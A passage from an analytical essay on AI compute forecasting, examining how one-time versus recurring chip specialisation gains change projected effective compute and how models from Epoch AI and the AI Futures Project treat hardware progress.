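After ten years, effective compute is 3.6 times as high in the recurring case as in the one-time case, where developers reach the same level about nine months later. If chip speed without the tensor-core gain grew 34% a year instead of 43%, the gap would be 6.7-fold, or about 14 months.

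The uncertainty about algorithms is far larger. Using Patel and Han's 1.57-fold growth instead of threefold growth makes either total about 650 times smaller. So Cotra and Davidson could be roughly right about chips and still forecast far too little effective compute.

Specialisation matters more when the other factors slow down. If spending stayed flat and algorithmic efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, a 3.6-fold gap would take almost two years to close instead of nine months.

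### Current models

Recent models still seldom separate specialisation from other chip improvements. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* lets users set investment and algorithmic progress. In *GATE*, also from Epoch AI, a forecaster can represent the end of specialisation by lowering the ceiling on hardware progress, but that ceiling applies to all hardware gains combined. If the years used to set such a model's parameters include a one-time jump in chip performance, the model will overestimate how productive chip research will be afterwards.

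The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on software. Its model takes the future supply of computation as given and calculates software efficiency from researchers' work, AI labour and the computation available for experiments. It doesn't simulate research on chips, so any assumption about chip specialisation has to come from the forecast of how much computation developers will have.

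In such models, chip progress also affects software. The link is especially strong in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where halving growth in computation also halves growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. This implies that algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

Under this rule, the projection depends much more on how it treats specialisation. Without further specialisation, physical compute grows 1.75-fold a year instead of twofold, which is 19% slower on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, it falls from threefold to 2.4-fold a year, and the gap between the two cases after ten years is about 28-fold instead of 3.6-fold.
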